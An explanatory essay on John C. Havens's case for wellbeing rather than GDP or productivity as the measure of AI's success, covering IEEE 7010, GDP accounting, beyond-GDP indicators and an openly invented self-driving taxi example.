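# John C. Havens on wellbeing as the goal of AI

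## Who is John C. Havens, and what does he think AI is for?

John C. Havens is an American writer who came to AI ethics from theatre and public relations. Since 2015 he has worked with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with about half a million members that also writes technical standards. His central claim is that AI succeeds only if it leaves people and ecosystems better off, and that higher output or profit is not enough. He also argues that whoever builds a system has to settle on that aim before design begins. The usual practice is to build first and deal with the harm later, which he calls "ethics as an afterthought" in Wadsworth's *Faith, AI, and the Planet*, a write-up of a podcast conversation from 2026.

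The two claims are separate. A company that made productivity its goal on the first day of a project and kept to it throughout would satisfy the claim about timing but not the one about the aim. Havens tends to argue for both at once.

Havens began leading IEEE's AI ethics program in 2015 as its founding executive director. According to the IEEE Standards Association's staff profile, *John C. Havens*, he is now Director of Emerging Technologies and Strategic Development there and Global Director of Planet Positive 2030, a sustainability program. *John C. Havens*, a profile from Georgetown University's Berkley Center, describes the AI ethics post in the past tense.

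Havens usually says that he is speaking for himself. In Byford and Havens's *Metrics for wellbeing with John C. Havens* (2019), an episode of the Machine Ethics Podcast, he explained that he was "speaking as John" because IEEE's board had not approved everything he might say. The caution is sensible, since IEEE publishes what its working groups can agree on and some of his own opinions are much stronger.

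### Wellbeing, GDP and A/IS

For more than a decade, Havens has disputed the view, common among governments, that a rising gross domestic product (GDP) is a sign that a country is doing well. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period.

Wellbeing is how well a life or a society is going. It includes health, relationships, work, the environment and people's own view of their lives, with good mood at most a small part. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2016), Havens distinguishes "hedonic happiness", which is passing, mood-based pleasure, from a lasting rise in satisfaction with one's life. He doesn't object to such pleasure, but he thinks chasing it wears people out. He also calls the lasting kind "flourishing", and in the 2026 conversation he ties it to *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for a life that goes well as a whole. According to Wadsworth,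 he means the flourishing of a community as well as of a person.

Havens also speaks of ecosystems flourishing. The word can't mean quite the same thing there, because an ecosystem has no opinion about its own life. In a February 2024 essay for Sustainable Brands, he describes regeneration as restoring the systems people depend on and improving those systems' ability to restore themselves. This suggests that, for him, an ecosystem flourishes when it can keep itself going.

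Researchers can measure wellbeing through self-reported satisfaction or through objective measures such as life expectancy, income and air quality. The results sometimes disagree. Havens cites the documentary *Happy*, which contrasts a cheerful rickshaw driver, who has little money but many relatives who love him, with a Japanese woman whose husband died because of his punishing job. The driver would rank low on income but presumably not on satisfaction. Two cases from one film can't establish anything general about money and happiness, and Havens does not use the contrast to excuse poverty. He told Byford that a loving family does not make it acceptable to live without drinkable water.

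Havens complains that technology companies observe people almost entirely from the outside. They use sensors and tracking software to record what people do, he said in Beard's *Author and Hieroglyph Community Member John C. Havens* (2015), but people never get to say what they feel or think.

The last term is A/IS, for autonomous and intelligent systems, which IEEE documents use for what most people call AI. Havens avoids the term "AI" because journalists have attached it to stories in which machines either save humanity or kill it, and because the word "intelligence" leads people to imagine a human mind. He prefers to describe what a system does. For instance, a car that holds a set speed is automated, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

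### A route through theatre and public relations

Havens went to college to become a Christian minister and studied history and theatre along the way. He says he is not an engineer, an ethicist or an economist. He credits exegesis, the close study of texts and their sources, with shaping how he now looks at technology. His faith also gives him a premise that underlies the rest of his thinking, that every person has worth simply by being born. If that is right, a machine that outperforms a person does not make that person less valuable. People can accept this premise without sharing his religion, since human rights law starts from much the same one.

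He then acted professionally for more than fifteen years, including on Broadway, and he still draws on that experience. In Vaidyanathan's *Faith, Love, and AI with John Havens*, a podcast interview online by December 2025, he says that when the lights go down in a theatre, the audience knows that what follows is not real. A chatbot that opens by asking how it can help gives a newcomer no such cue, and Havens considers that manipulative.

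Havens learned how the tracking works from his career in public relations. He was executive vice president for social media at Porter Novelli and has counselled clients such as Gillette and HP. He likes to say that no marketing funnel ends in abstinence. Marketers try to move a person from awareness to purchase to recommendation, and they never conclude that the person has bought enough.

Havens's father, a psychiatrist who had Parkinson's disease, died in 2011. Havens took up positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, partly as a homage to him. He also founded the H(app)athon Project, a nonprofit that used smartphone surveys to connect people's happiness to action. His father's illness also influenced his thinking about AI. *Heartificial Intelligence* opens with an invented scene in which a doctor offers a brain implant to the narrator's nine-year-old daughter, who has Parkinson's.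 The narrator worries that someone could hack the device. Havens writes that he would use the technology if the choice were real, and he describes himself as "pro-human" and not anti-AI.

AI became Havens's subject in 2012 and 2013, when he was interviewing experts for a series of articles in the online magazine Mashable. He assumed that somebody would point him to an established code of ethics for AI. Nearly everyone pointed him to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from science fiction stories and tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order. British research councils had published principles for robot designers in 2011, so the anecdote is better evidence of what his contacts knew than of what existed. Still, it shows a gap in the profession, since experts asked about its ethics cited fiction. The articles grew into *Heartificial Intelligence*,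 and the IEEE program he led later produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations, and proposed standards.

### From personal values to the planet

Havens's early work is about individuals. *Hacking H(app)iness* is a hopeful 2014 book about wearable devices and personal data. According to Kirkus Reviews (2014), Havens wanted people to own their data, share or sell it as they chose, and learn from it which habits improved their lives. He also imagined a world in which people are judged by their deeds. The reviewer thought the subject was important but called his confidence that people could control and profit from their data "rose-colored".

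One scenario in the book supports the reviewer's doubts. As Sustainable Brands' *Can Taking Control of Our Personal Data Change the World?* retells it, a nightclub bouncer scans each guest's face, a screen shows what that person has done for others, and anyone without the right credentials stays outside. Whatever Havens intended, the scene shows that people can use any public measure of goodness to exclude others.

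By 2016 he was more worried. In *Heartificial Intelligence* he asked how machines will know what people value if people don't know themselves. He argued that software already infers values from behaviour, so anyone who hasn't worked out what matters to them leaves that to programmers and advertisers. He wanted people to name their values, check whether they lived by them, and eventually put them in a form that machines could read. He also thought people could delegate only so much, because no app can live a good life for them. Kirkus Reviews (2015) found the book "astute" and described a dystopian first half followed by self-help exercises. The exercises show that Havens then thought the remedy lay largely with the reader.

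That remedy is limited because a person can know exactly what they value and still have no say over how an employer or a platform uses AI. Havens gave part of an answer in the same book, in a chapter on national alternatives to GDP, and this became a larger part of his work over the next few years. In a May 2018 keynote on engineering, identity and economics, he called AI neither good nor evil in itself but "not inert" (Havens, 2018). By the time of the Byford and Havens interview, he was praising New Zealand's wellbeing budget and asking businesses to give people and planet the same weight as profit.

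Havens kept his older themes even as his emphasis changed. In *While We Remain* (2018), an essay for the *Wilson Quarterly*, he still argued that the greatest threat from AI was people's unwillingness to name their values and live by them. The essay opens with a story set in April 2026, in which a device that reads the narrator's brain activity won't allow him coffee until he has taken his antidepressants.

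The planet became a leading concern for Havens around 2022, when he began working formally on sustainability. Planet Positive 2030's launch campaign set goals that it called "impossible", according to IEEE Region 6, the organisation's western United States branch: to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to half their 2005 level by 2030, to increase the regeneration of ecosystems significantly, and to identify the technology needed. Luiken and Havens (2024), in *Imagine The Future We Can Build Together*, present the 2030 cut as a necessary step towards net zero emissions in 2050. Maike Luiken, an IEEE volunteer leader, chairs the program.

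IEEE Planet Positive 2030 defines "positive" as giving back more to the planet than one removes, and contrasts this with a "climate neutral" mindset. A data centre that only cancelled out its own emissions would be neutral, and so would fall short. IEEE Planet Positive 2030 also asks that humans and nature flourish "for seven generations and beyond". A standards body can write guidance and bring people together, though it can't cut a country's emissions itself. IEEE's *SusTech Talk December 2025* (2025) describes local communities, beginning in Miami, as a major focus of that year.

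The program's main document is a compendium called *Strong Sustainability by Design*, which led to a new series of IEEE sustainability standards, the 7800 series. "Strong sustainability" is a term from ecological economics for the view that manufactured wealth can't make up for the loss of nature. A town that loses its groundwater, for example, can't make up for it by getting richer. *Ethically Aligned Design* had promised to prioritise "human well-being", but the compendium's subtitle speaks of "Ecosystem and Human Flourishing", which puts ecosystems before humans.

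### The planet first, then the tool

Havens explains this position most fully in the conversation that Wadsworth wrote up for the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings together religious leaders and scholars alongside the G20 summits. The conversation seems to date from mid-2026, because the Forum's list of podcast episodes runs to 28 April 2026 and doesn't include it. Much of the write-up is Wadsworth's paraphrase.

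Havens thinks people should first ask what would help the planet, and the people and species on it, to flourish, and only then ask which tool serves that end. He thinks asking how AI will help the planet is the wrong place to start. His order leaves open the possibility that the best tool is not AI. If a town's wells are running low, officials who start from AI will look for something to predict or optimise, and may buy software that forecasts demand. If they start by asking how to protect the aquifer, they might still buy the software, but they might also mend the pipes or pay farmers to change crops.

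This works well for a product with one purpose. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its builders can't list its uses in advance and the most valuable ones may be uses nobody was looking for. The developer could still settle some things beforehand, such as where to build and how much water to draw, but couldn't fully follow the instruction to "decide what it is for."

The ordering rests on the idea that the planet is an actor and not a resource. Havens supports this idea partly with religion, citing *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, for the view that humans are stewards of creation and not its masters. He also points to Indigenous traditions that treat water as sacred, and argues from physics that nobody can keep drawing down a finite supply. The physical argument is sound and gives everyone a reason to use water carefully, but it doesn't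 make the planet an actor, because a resource that can run out is still a resource. The stronger idea, that the Earth has claims of its own, depends on the religious and Indigenous sources.

In the Sustainable Brands essay, Havens asks why people wouldn't have a conversation with Mother Earth to learn what she needs. The essay connects his older concern with human relationships to his newer one with ecology, and it is easy to follow as an appeal for humility. But it doesn't explain how anyone would find out what she needs. In practice, people will have to speak for nature, using measurements they have chosen.

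Havens asks people to say which AI they mean. He describes meeting a speaker who had used an AI tool to help rescue 150 women and children from sex trafficking. The tool ran on two laptops and used deep learning, which finds patterns in data such as photographs. He contrasts it with generative AI, which produces text or images and, in his account, depends on data centres three times the size of a football stadium. He says many of these centres draw drinking water in places where nobody has measured how much the local aquifer holds, and that neighbours bear the electricity costs.

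He is right that a single word covers both, and that an argument about one can mislead people about the other. But his labels don't separate the two cases correctly. Large language models are a form of deep learning, and small generative models run on a laptop. His two cases differ in the size of the model, the number of people using it, and where the computing happens. Someone who took his labels literally could approve a huge image-recognition system and reject a small text generator.

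Havens says that before anyone deploys a tool, they should be able to answer how much water is nearby. This question focuses on the place where the harm would occur, whereas a global average doesn't show what would happen to one town's wells. It is more useful to a company choosing a site for a data centre than to a person using a chatbot, who usually has no idea which data centre will respond. The company should also ask how much water the community can spare.

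Havens told Vaidyanathan, "I think all use of GenAI, any GenAI, is irresponsible," though he admitted that he sometimes uses ChatGPT himself. He objects that these systems are not narrow tools that someone can test, and that companies build them on people's work without permission. In the second half of the conversation, he said that all of this was "John, not IEEE". His objections may be good, but condemning every use of generative AI is hard to reconcile with his advice to name the application first.

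## Why does he reject GDP and productivity as measures of AI's success?

Havens thinks people build whatever earns them credit. If governments judge a year by GDP and investors judge a company by its returns, engineers will build AI that raises GDP and returns, and put off work on anything that isn't measured. He made this argument in his 2018 keynote to economists and bankers at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference, and again in his 2019 interview with Byford.

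GDP can rise when life gets worse, for example when an oil spill creates clean-up work. It also leaves out things that make life better, such as unpaid care for family members. Havens told the Atlanta audience that as long as companies are judged only on growth and shareholder returns, they have "no valid business reason" not to automate every job as fast as they can. He therefore wants them to adopt a triple bottom line, which means reporting results for people and the planet as well as profit. The three would count equally, so a chief executive who missed her environmental or social targets would lose her job.

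He does not want to abolish GDP or profit. In Atlanta he asked for "GDP plus", and he told Byford that he opposes only "exponential profit". The word "exponential" doesn't help much, since anything that grows by a steady percentage, even 2 percent a year, grows exponentially. He seems to mean growth that a company pursues without asking how much is enough.

IEEE has published a milder version of this argument. In a progress update on its ethics program, IEEE (2020) observed that people measure the value of autonomous and intelligent systems to society largely by economic production. It presented IEEE 7010, its recommended practice on wellbeing, as a way to look beyond GDP. The claim about automating every job and the proposal to dismiss chief executives are Havens's own.

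### The record shop and the oil spill

When Havens was 16, he worked in a record shop. One week his boss asked how much money they had made, and he answered $2,000, the value of the records they had sold. The boss told him to subtract his own pay, the rent and the other costs, which left about $600. Havens told Byford that GDP often leaves out this subtraction.

The story is a good lesson about shops, but it misleads people about GDP, which adds up each firm's value added, not its sales. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. Adding up sales would count the same record twice, once when the factory sold it to the shop and again when the shop sold it to a customer. Suppose the shop paid $800 for records, $300 in rent and $300 in wages, which leaves the $600 profit. Its value added is $2,000 minus $800 minus $300, or $900, which equals the wages plus the profit.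 Wages are included because they are income to the teenager, even though they are a cost to the boss. Subtracting them from GDP, as the boss did to work out the profit, would treat people's pay as a loss to the country.

One version of the point is sound. GDP is "gross" because statisticians don't subtract the wear on buildings and machines. If the shop's fittings lose $100 of value in a week, its net contribution is $800. Statisticians do publish a net figure for whole countries, but it gets little attention, and it has traditionally made no deduction for a felled forest or a drained aquifer. A country can therefore use up its natural wealth and mistakenly record the proceeds as income.

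Havens says that when a ship runs aground and spills oil, GDP registers only the jobs and output of the clean-up. Katrín Jakobsdóttir and Nicola Sturgeon, the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, use the same example in their *Time* article *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026). They point out that GDP goes up when a country fells a forest or cleans up a spill, but not when a parent looks after a child. But a spill also closes fisheries and keeps tourists away, and those losses do reduce GDP. Havens's example of a traffic jam is weaker still. Drivers burn more fuel, but they have less money for other things and arrive late for work, so GDP could easily fall. He can fairly say that GDP includes spending on repairs as output and doesn't subtract the damage that made the repairs necessary.

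His strongest example is unpaid care. If two neighbours stop looking after their own children and pay each other to do it instead, GDP rises, though the children get no more care than before. AI could create the same false impression of progress on a large scale. A company that sold robot companions to elderly people would add to GDP, even if the robots replaced visits from relatives that everyone preferred.

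### What he takes from other people

Havens's criticism is not new, and he doesn't claim it is. In 1934 Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress that these estimates could hardly show the nation's welfare, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Havens's hero is the economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom he compares to Eric Clapton. Stiglitz led a commission with Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, and Havens takes from its 2009 report the idea that governments can measure wellbeing directly.

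He gets the commission's message slightly wrong, though. He told the Atlanta audience that the report calls wellbeing easier to measure than productivity, and added, "That's his quote." The commission's well-known recommendation was that statisticians shift their emphasis from production to wellbeing, which doesn't imply that wellbeing is easier to measure.

Havens draws on Marilyn Waring, who wrote *If Women Counted*, for the point that national accounts leave out unpaid caregiving, and on Riane Eisler's "caring economics" to argue that economies should value it. He concludes that GDP should include caregiving. This is in tension with his complaint that GDP is the wrong measure, because putting a price on a mother's time would raise GDP, but GDP still wouldn't measure how she or her child is doing. The genuine progress indicator, which he also likes, has the same limitation because it starts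 from economic activity and adds or subtracts money values for things like housework and pollution. Havens calls the formula simple, and the arithmetic is, but economists disagree about the prices, and Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* that experts have to decide which items to add or subtract.

Havens recommends Kate Raworth's *Doughnut Economics* without discussing it in detail. Raworth pictures a ring-shaped space in which people use enough resources to meet everyone's needs but not so many that they damage the systems the planet depends on. That would give Havens a definition of "enough", which he lacks. He also takes up the Better Life Index, a website from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Visitors decide how much weight to give health, income or housing and see how countries compare. He likes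 it because people have to say what they value. But the OECD warns against using the index to track change over time, according to Burger and colleagues.

His history is unreliable in places. He says that Bhutan got the idea of Gross National Happiness from a speech Robert Kennedy gave about a year before he died. Kennedy gave the speech in March 1968, less than three months before his death, and the usual account credits the idea to Bhutan's fourth king in the 1970s. Havens also told Byford, while trying to remember a newspaper story, that suicide had gone up by something like 40 percent in a year. The US rate rose by about a third between 1999 and 2017, a terrible but slow increase that started long before the technology he was discussing.

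### Companies don't maximise GDP

A story Havens tells shows why the step from GDP to automation is the weakest in the argument. Around 2014 he interviewed a lawyer who employed ten junior associates at about $50,000 each. The lawyer could buy software for about $250,000, dismiss all ten, raise productivity by 70 percent and cut errors by 85 percent. He asked Havens what he should do, and Havens didn't know.

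The associates cost $500,000 a year, so the software would pay for itself in six months. The lawyer would have faced the same choice if the United States had replaced GDP with a wellbeing index, because companies pursue profit and a new national statistic doesn't change what is profitable.

Even for a company that cares only about profit, "every human job" is too strong. Some machines cost more than the people they would replace, and some customers will pay extra for a person, as theatre audiences do. Still, Havens is right that the profit motive pushes companies to replace people. The lawyer would keep the savings, while the associates, their families and perhaps the taxpayer would bear most of the costs. GDP wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it adds wages and profits together without showing who receives them.

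Havens also distrusts the common reassurance that machines will take the tedious jobs and free people for meaningful ones. He says nobody follows it with the address of a website that will pay your bills while you retrain. Some recent evidence supports his suspicion. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared 417 occupations using estimates of exposure to automation from 2013 and 2023. On the older estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying. On the newer ones, which take account of large language models, that relationship weakens or even reverses, and the exposed jobs include teaching and therapy. Exposure is not the same as replacement, since a therapist might use AI for her notes and keep all her clients, but the newer estimates do undermine the assumption that AI will take the boring work first.

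So what would change the lawyer's sum? Havens has several answers, and they differ a good deal in strength.

One of Havens's arguments is that decency is profitable. He cites the business scholar Michael Porter's idea of "shared value" and a company whose business improved because it gave its Costa Rican coffee growers better food and housing. The argument is useful where kindness and profit coincide, but the lawyer's case is hard because they don't coincide there.

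Another is for companies to commit themselves to social and environmental standards, in some cases by changing their legal structure. Havens praises Patagonia, Danone and the B Corps, which have made such commitments. He told Byford that companies otherwise have a legal mandate to increase shareholder growth exponentially. That overstates the law, at least in the United States, where directors have wide discretion and the Supreme Court noted in 2014 that corporate law doesn't require profit at the expense of everything else. The pressure comes more from shareholders than from the law. For example, Danone wrote social and environmental goals into its articles of association in 2020. In March 2021 its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed them, after activist investors complained about the company's financial performance. This is almost the reverse of the dismissal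 Havens imagines. Patagonia has kept to its mission more easily, but it had no outside shareholders to satisfy, and in 2022 its founder gave the company to a trust and a nonprofit.

This is why his proposal about chief executives matters more than it may seem. He joked in Atlanta that he sounded like a lunatic, but he was describing what would happen if policy changed, and a binding target is the only item on his list that would apply to companies that didn't volunteer. Dave Karpf (2026) argues more generally in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. Havens doesn't work out the details. Someone would have to choose the targets and decide how many tonnes of carbon balance a million dollars of profit, because "equal" weight has no clear meaning until then. O'Neill and colleagues would go further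 and change who owns AI companies, through cooperatives, nonprofits or public ownership. They also want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, which is well beyond "GDP plus".

His last answer is government budgets. A national statistic can make a difference here, because ministers do respond to the numbers voters judge them on. In 2019 his favourite example was New Zealand, where the Labour government had just published its first "wellbeing budget", whose priorities included mental health and child poverty. He told Byford that the country was tying its AI plans to this budget. A 2020 law then required governments to set out wellbeing objectives alongside their budgets. But a new government can still redirect the money. Labour lost office in 2023, and the National-led government that followed dropped the label and emphasised growth. When it published a national AI strategy in July 2025,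 it argued for AI largely on the grounds of productivity.

### Doesn't growth make people better off anyway?

Someone could accept everything Havens says about what GDP leaves out and still think GDP is a good guide to wellbeing. People in richer countries live longer and, on average, report being more satisfied with their lives. If AI makes countries much richer, wellbeing might improve without anyone aiming at it.

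Economists have argued about this since 1974, when Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008, with more data, that happiness generally rises as countries grow richer, though they agreed that the United States was an exception. Burger and colleagues, one of whom has published with Easterlin, are closer to his view. But they think growth goes with rising wellbeing where governments promote full employment, maintain safety nets and limit inequality, and that its benefits can disappear where governments don't.

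Part of the dispute is about how happiness is measured. GDP has no upper limit, but a person who rates her life from 0 to 10 can't go above 10. People also get used to improvements. Happiness scores might therefore stay flat despite real gains in health or comfort, so flat scores don't prove that growth did nothing.

There is more agreement about who gains most from extra money. Surveys usually find that satisfaction rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles, so an extra $1,000 does far more for someone living on $1,000 a year than for someone living on $50,000. The wealth AI creates could therefore improve wellbeing a great deal or very little, depending on who receives it. In Atlanta, Havens quoted a PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, alongside a warning about inequality by Stiglitz and the economist Anton Korinek.

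I think this leaves Havens with a narrower but more defensible claim than the one he makes. GDP growth is decent evidence that life is improving when a country is poor and distributes income fairly, but much worse evidence when the country is rich and the growth comes from replacing workers.

### One number or thirty-one?

The beyond-GDP movement has advanced since Havens gave his talks. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, including Stiglitz, to recommend indicators that countries could use alongside GDP. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes 31, covering areas such as health, work, life satisfaction, inequality and the state of nature. Like Havens, the group would keep GDP, but it gives growth more credit than he does, for helping to pay for schools and health systems and, indirectly, for longer lives. The group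 also argues, much as Havens did to the bankers in 2018, that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic", because faster productivity growth might come with mass unemployment and new weapons.

A set of 31 indicators is hard to interpret when some go up and others go down. Burger and colleagues think this is one reason why such sets, which economists call dashboards, have never displaced GDP. A government can pick out the figures that suit it, and a dashboard doesn't show how much one indicator matters compared with another. Burger and colleagues would use people's own rating of their lives as the single headline number and the other indicators to explain why it moves.

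This would address Havens's concern for people but not his concern for the planet. As Burger and colleagues admit, a generation could report high satisfaction while ruining the environment for the next one. His triple bottom line has the same problem as the dashboard, with three numbers instead of 31. If a company raised its profits, improved its workers' health and drained the local aquifer, counting the three results equally could make the aquifer look like an acceptable loss. A minimum standard for each of the three measures would suit his purposes better.

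Governments haven't agreed on this either. According to the UN (2026) timeline of the negotiations, some countries want no headline number, some want a few and some want a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November 2026 and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. Britain already has a compromise. It publishes 59 measures every year and seven headline ones every quarter, according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026).

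### The request nobody would make

Havens listed things his Atlanta audience would never hear anyone say about AI. One was that companies should "take a couple years and slow down", even with trillions of dollars at stake, so that policy could catch up and everyone would be taken care of. He always heard "don't hinder innovation" instead, which he translated as "don't mess with my money".

People now make that request, including some who run AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped for "an extra year or two", about as much time as Havens did. He listed serious economic disruption among the risks and wanted more time for public deliberation, which is close to what Havens had in mind. But he mainly proposed using the time to make sure that companies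 can control their systems.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still described a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the reasons were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, which did not include wellbeing in Havens's sense.

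The delay counts against Havens's view that money always decides. Amodei argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that rivals copy them when they start losing candidates. That would be the kind of business reason for restraint that Havens said didn't exist. But Amodei has an interest in believing this, and six weeks is much less than a couple of years. The extra time also wouldn't have helped the lawyer's ten associates, since a secure and well-aligned model could do their work just as cheaply.

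## How would wellbeing become a target that engineers can use?

In January 2017 a group of AI researchers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles, the first of which makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of AI research. Havens loved the word "beneficial", but in Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017) he said that someone has to define it and say who benefits. He suggested that a developer could take about ten existing indicators, from sources such as the OECD's Better Life Index or the UN's development goals, and try to raise them. If they rose, the developer could point to them to show what it means by benefit.

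Outsiders could check such a claim, which they can't do with a promise to benefit humanity. Havens similarly said that two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still go through a checklist together, and that one of them can ask why it stops at item 10 and leaves out items 11 to 15. But a lot depends on who chooses the measures. A company that sells fitness trackers could pick ten measures of exercise and heart health, leave out anxiety and sleep, and truthfully report a success.

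IEEE's ethics program spent the next three years on the problem. The third version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in March 2019, has a chapter on human wellbeing and makes it a primary criterion of success for autonomous and intelligent systems. A companion paper, IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, supports combining objective measures with surveys because crime can fall without people feeling any safer.

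The IEEE 7010 standard set out the procedure in 2020. Havens co-wrote a paper about it, *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020). All four authors belonged to the standard's working group, but they were giving their own views, not IEEE's. The standard sorts wellbeing into twelve domains: affect (people's moods and feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work.

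Nobody is required to follow IEEE 7010. It is a "recommended practice", which sets out what people should do, whereas a full IEEE standard sets out what they must do to claim compliance. Even a full standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Schiff and colleagues think that following the practice could still help a company show good faith, reduce its liability or win public contracts. An engineer who wants to follow it needs her employer to agree. Havens told Conn that engineers often receive blueprints with orders to build, and that those who object can only blow the whistle or quit.

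### The five activities

Havens's favourite example is the self-driving car. He told Byford that a city with fewer cars could turn car parks into green space, and that families could turn their seats to face each other, as at a dinner table. Byford suspected that developers would build on the car parks instead. An indicator for green space would show which of them was right, but it wouldn't create any green space.

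Suppose a company wants to run a fleet of self-driving taxis in a city of 100,000 adults. The company, the city and all the figures given for them are invented.

The wellbeing impact assessment starts with internal analysis and engagement. The company asks what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including unintended users), who else it might affect, and which good and bad effects are likely. For the fleet, unintended users might include parents who send small children across town alone, and the others affected would include pedestrians, bus drivers, and residents of the streets where empty cars wait. The company then interviews users and the others affected. Schiff and colleagues want these interviews to go well beyond ordinary product testing. For example, a firm that sells AI for criminal justice should talk to people caught up in the justice system as well as to the officials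 who buy the product.

Next, the company builds a dashboard of indicators. For each indicator, it records the source, the domain, why it chose the indicator and any changes it has made. Some changes are unavoidable because many established indicators describe whole countries and the fleet serves one city. But every change makes the results harder to compare with anyone else's, so Schiff and colleagues advise staying close to indicators that researchers have already validated.

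The company then measures the indicators before launch, both in the city and in a similar population without the cars, and again at intervals afterwards. This data collection could conflict with Havens's views on privacy. He told Conn that he would choose a car that didn't harvest data about his face and eye movements, but Schiff and colleagues list facial expressions among the data an assessment might use. They acknowledge the tension and, because IEEE 7010 is not a data protection standard, point to privacy-preserving methods and European law. A questionnaire that passengers can decline would fit better with what Havens calls data agency, people's power to set the terms on which others use data about them.

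In the fourth activity, the company analyses the data and changes the system. If pedestrians can't tell whether a car has seen them, the company might add a light that signals when it has. The last activity is to repeat the process, with better indicators where the old ones missed something. Publishing the findings is optional, so a bad result might never become public.

### The fleet after two years

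Here is what the company might find.

| Indicator (domain) | City with the fleet | Similar city without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious road injuries per year (health) | 100 → 80 | 100 → 90 |
| Residents who feel safe crossing the road (human settlements) | 70% → 64% | 70% → 70% |
| Average commute (work) | 34 → 30 minutes | 34 → 34 minutes |
| Carbon dioxide from road traffic per year (environment) | 200,000 → 210,000 tonnes | 200,000 → 190,000 tonnes |
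| Average life satisfaction, 0 to 10 (satisfaction with life) | 7.0 → 7.1 | 7.0 → 7.0 |

In this city, self-driving taxis increase emissions because cheap rides encourage people to travel more and the taxis drive around empty between passengers. Havens, by contrast, expects self-driving cars to reduce emissions.

Serious injuries fell by 20 a year in the city where the fleet operates and by 10 in the other city, so the company probably deserves credit for preventing only about 10. Emissions rose by 10,000 tonnes in the first city and fell by 10,000 in the second, so by the same comparison the fleet added about 20,000 tonnes. Both estimates assume that the two cities would have changed in the same way without the fleet. If the first city also lowered its speed limits that year, the company could be getting credit for injuries that the lower limits prevented.

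Life satisfaction is even harder to use. People's answers typically differ by about two points, so if each survey reached 1,000 people, a rise of 0.1 could easily be chance. The company would need more than 6,000 people in each survey to detect a change that small reliably, and would still have to rule out everything else that affects how people feel about their lives. Schiff and colleagues accept that attribution is difficult, but see this as a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it. That is fair for road injuries, which cars cause directly, but much less convincing for life satisfaction, which would be a poor guide to whether one product had worked.

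Even if the city knew exactly which changes the fleet had caused, it would have to weigh the gains against the losses. If it counts only injuries and emissions, and values each avoided injury at $300,000, avoiding ten is worth $3 million. In 2021 the US government estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $51, which puts the cost of the extra emissions at about $1 million and makes the fleet a success. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate was about $190, which raises the cost to $3.8 million and makes the same fleet a failure. A dashboard avoids this arithmetic by showing each indicator separately, but someone still has to decide whether to keep the cars.

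The city's surveys also leave out the people who would suffer most from the emissions, who live elsewhere or haven't been born. IEEE 7010 defines wellbeing as human flourishing "within a thriving ecological environment", which makes nature a condition of people's wellbeing. Havens wants ecosystems to flourish too, so for him a fixed limit on emissions would again be safer than treating them as a harm that shorter commutes could outweigh.

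The average also doesn't show who loses. Suppose 2,000 of the city's adults drove taxis or buses, lost their jobs to the fleet and fell from 7 to 5 on the satisfaction scale. If everyone else rose from 7 to 7.15, the average would still be 7.1. A breakdown by occupation would reveal the drivers' loss, but only if the company had asked about occupation. Even then, a random survey of 1,000 people would include only about 20 drivers.

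### Who isn't in the room?

Havens had worked on the problem with averages before the standard came out, as executive director of the Council on Extended Intelligence, a group that IEEE set up with the MIT Media Lab. In 2019 the council's *The Case for Extended Intelligence* called averages "inherently misleading". It illustrated this with sixteen graphs of what appears to be invented data, with very different shapes, including curves, separate clusters and a single extreme point. All sixteen have the same correlation, 0.5, so someone who saw only that number couldn't tell them apart.

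"Inherently misleading" is too strong. The fleet city's average is accurate, and it misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that everyone gained. The Council itself accepted that people have to summarise data somehow. Its more useful recommendation was to look at individuals, communities and societies together, and check for inequality at each level.

The Council also argued that no single culture's values can serve as the measure of human progress, because people in different places weigh the parts of a good life differently. One member, Ali Shah, asked for a framework that would work both for him in Britain and for his extended family in Kashmir. This is a problem for any company that wants one dashboard for every market. Even small design choices vary across cultures, such as a robot's eye contact, an example Havens used in his 2018 keynote.

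Some of the Council's proposed research is hard to reconcile with its concern for people's own values. It suggested inferring mental health from wearable sensors, facial expressions, social media posts and phone records. The Council wanted researchers to check the results against clinicians' judgements and to respect privacy, but they would still be observing people from outside, which Havens objects to when companies do it.

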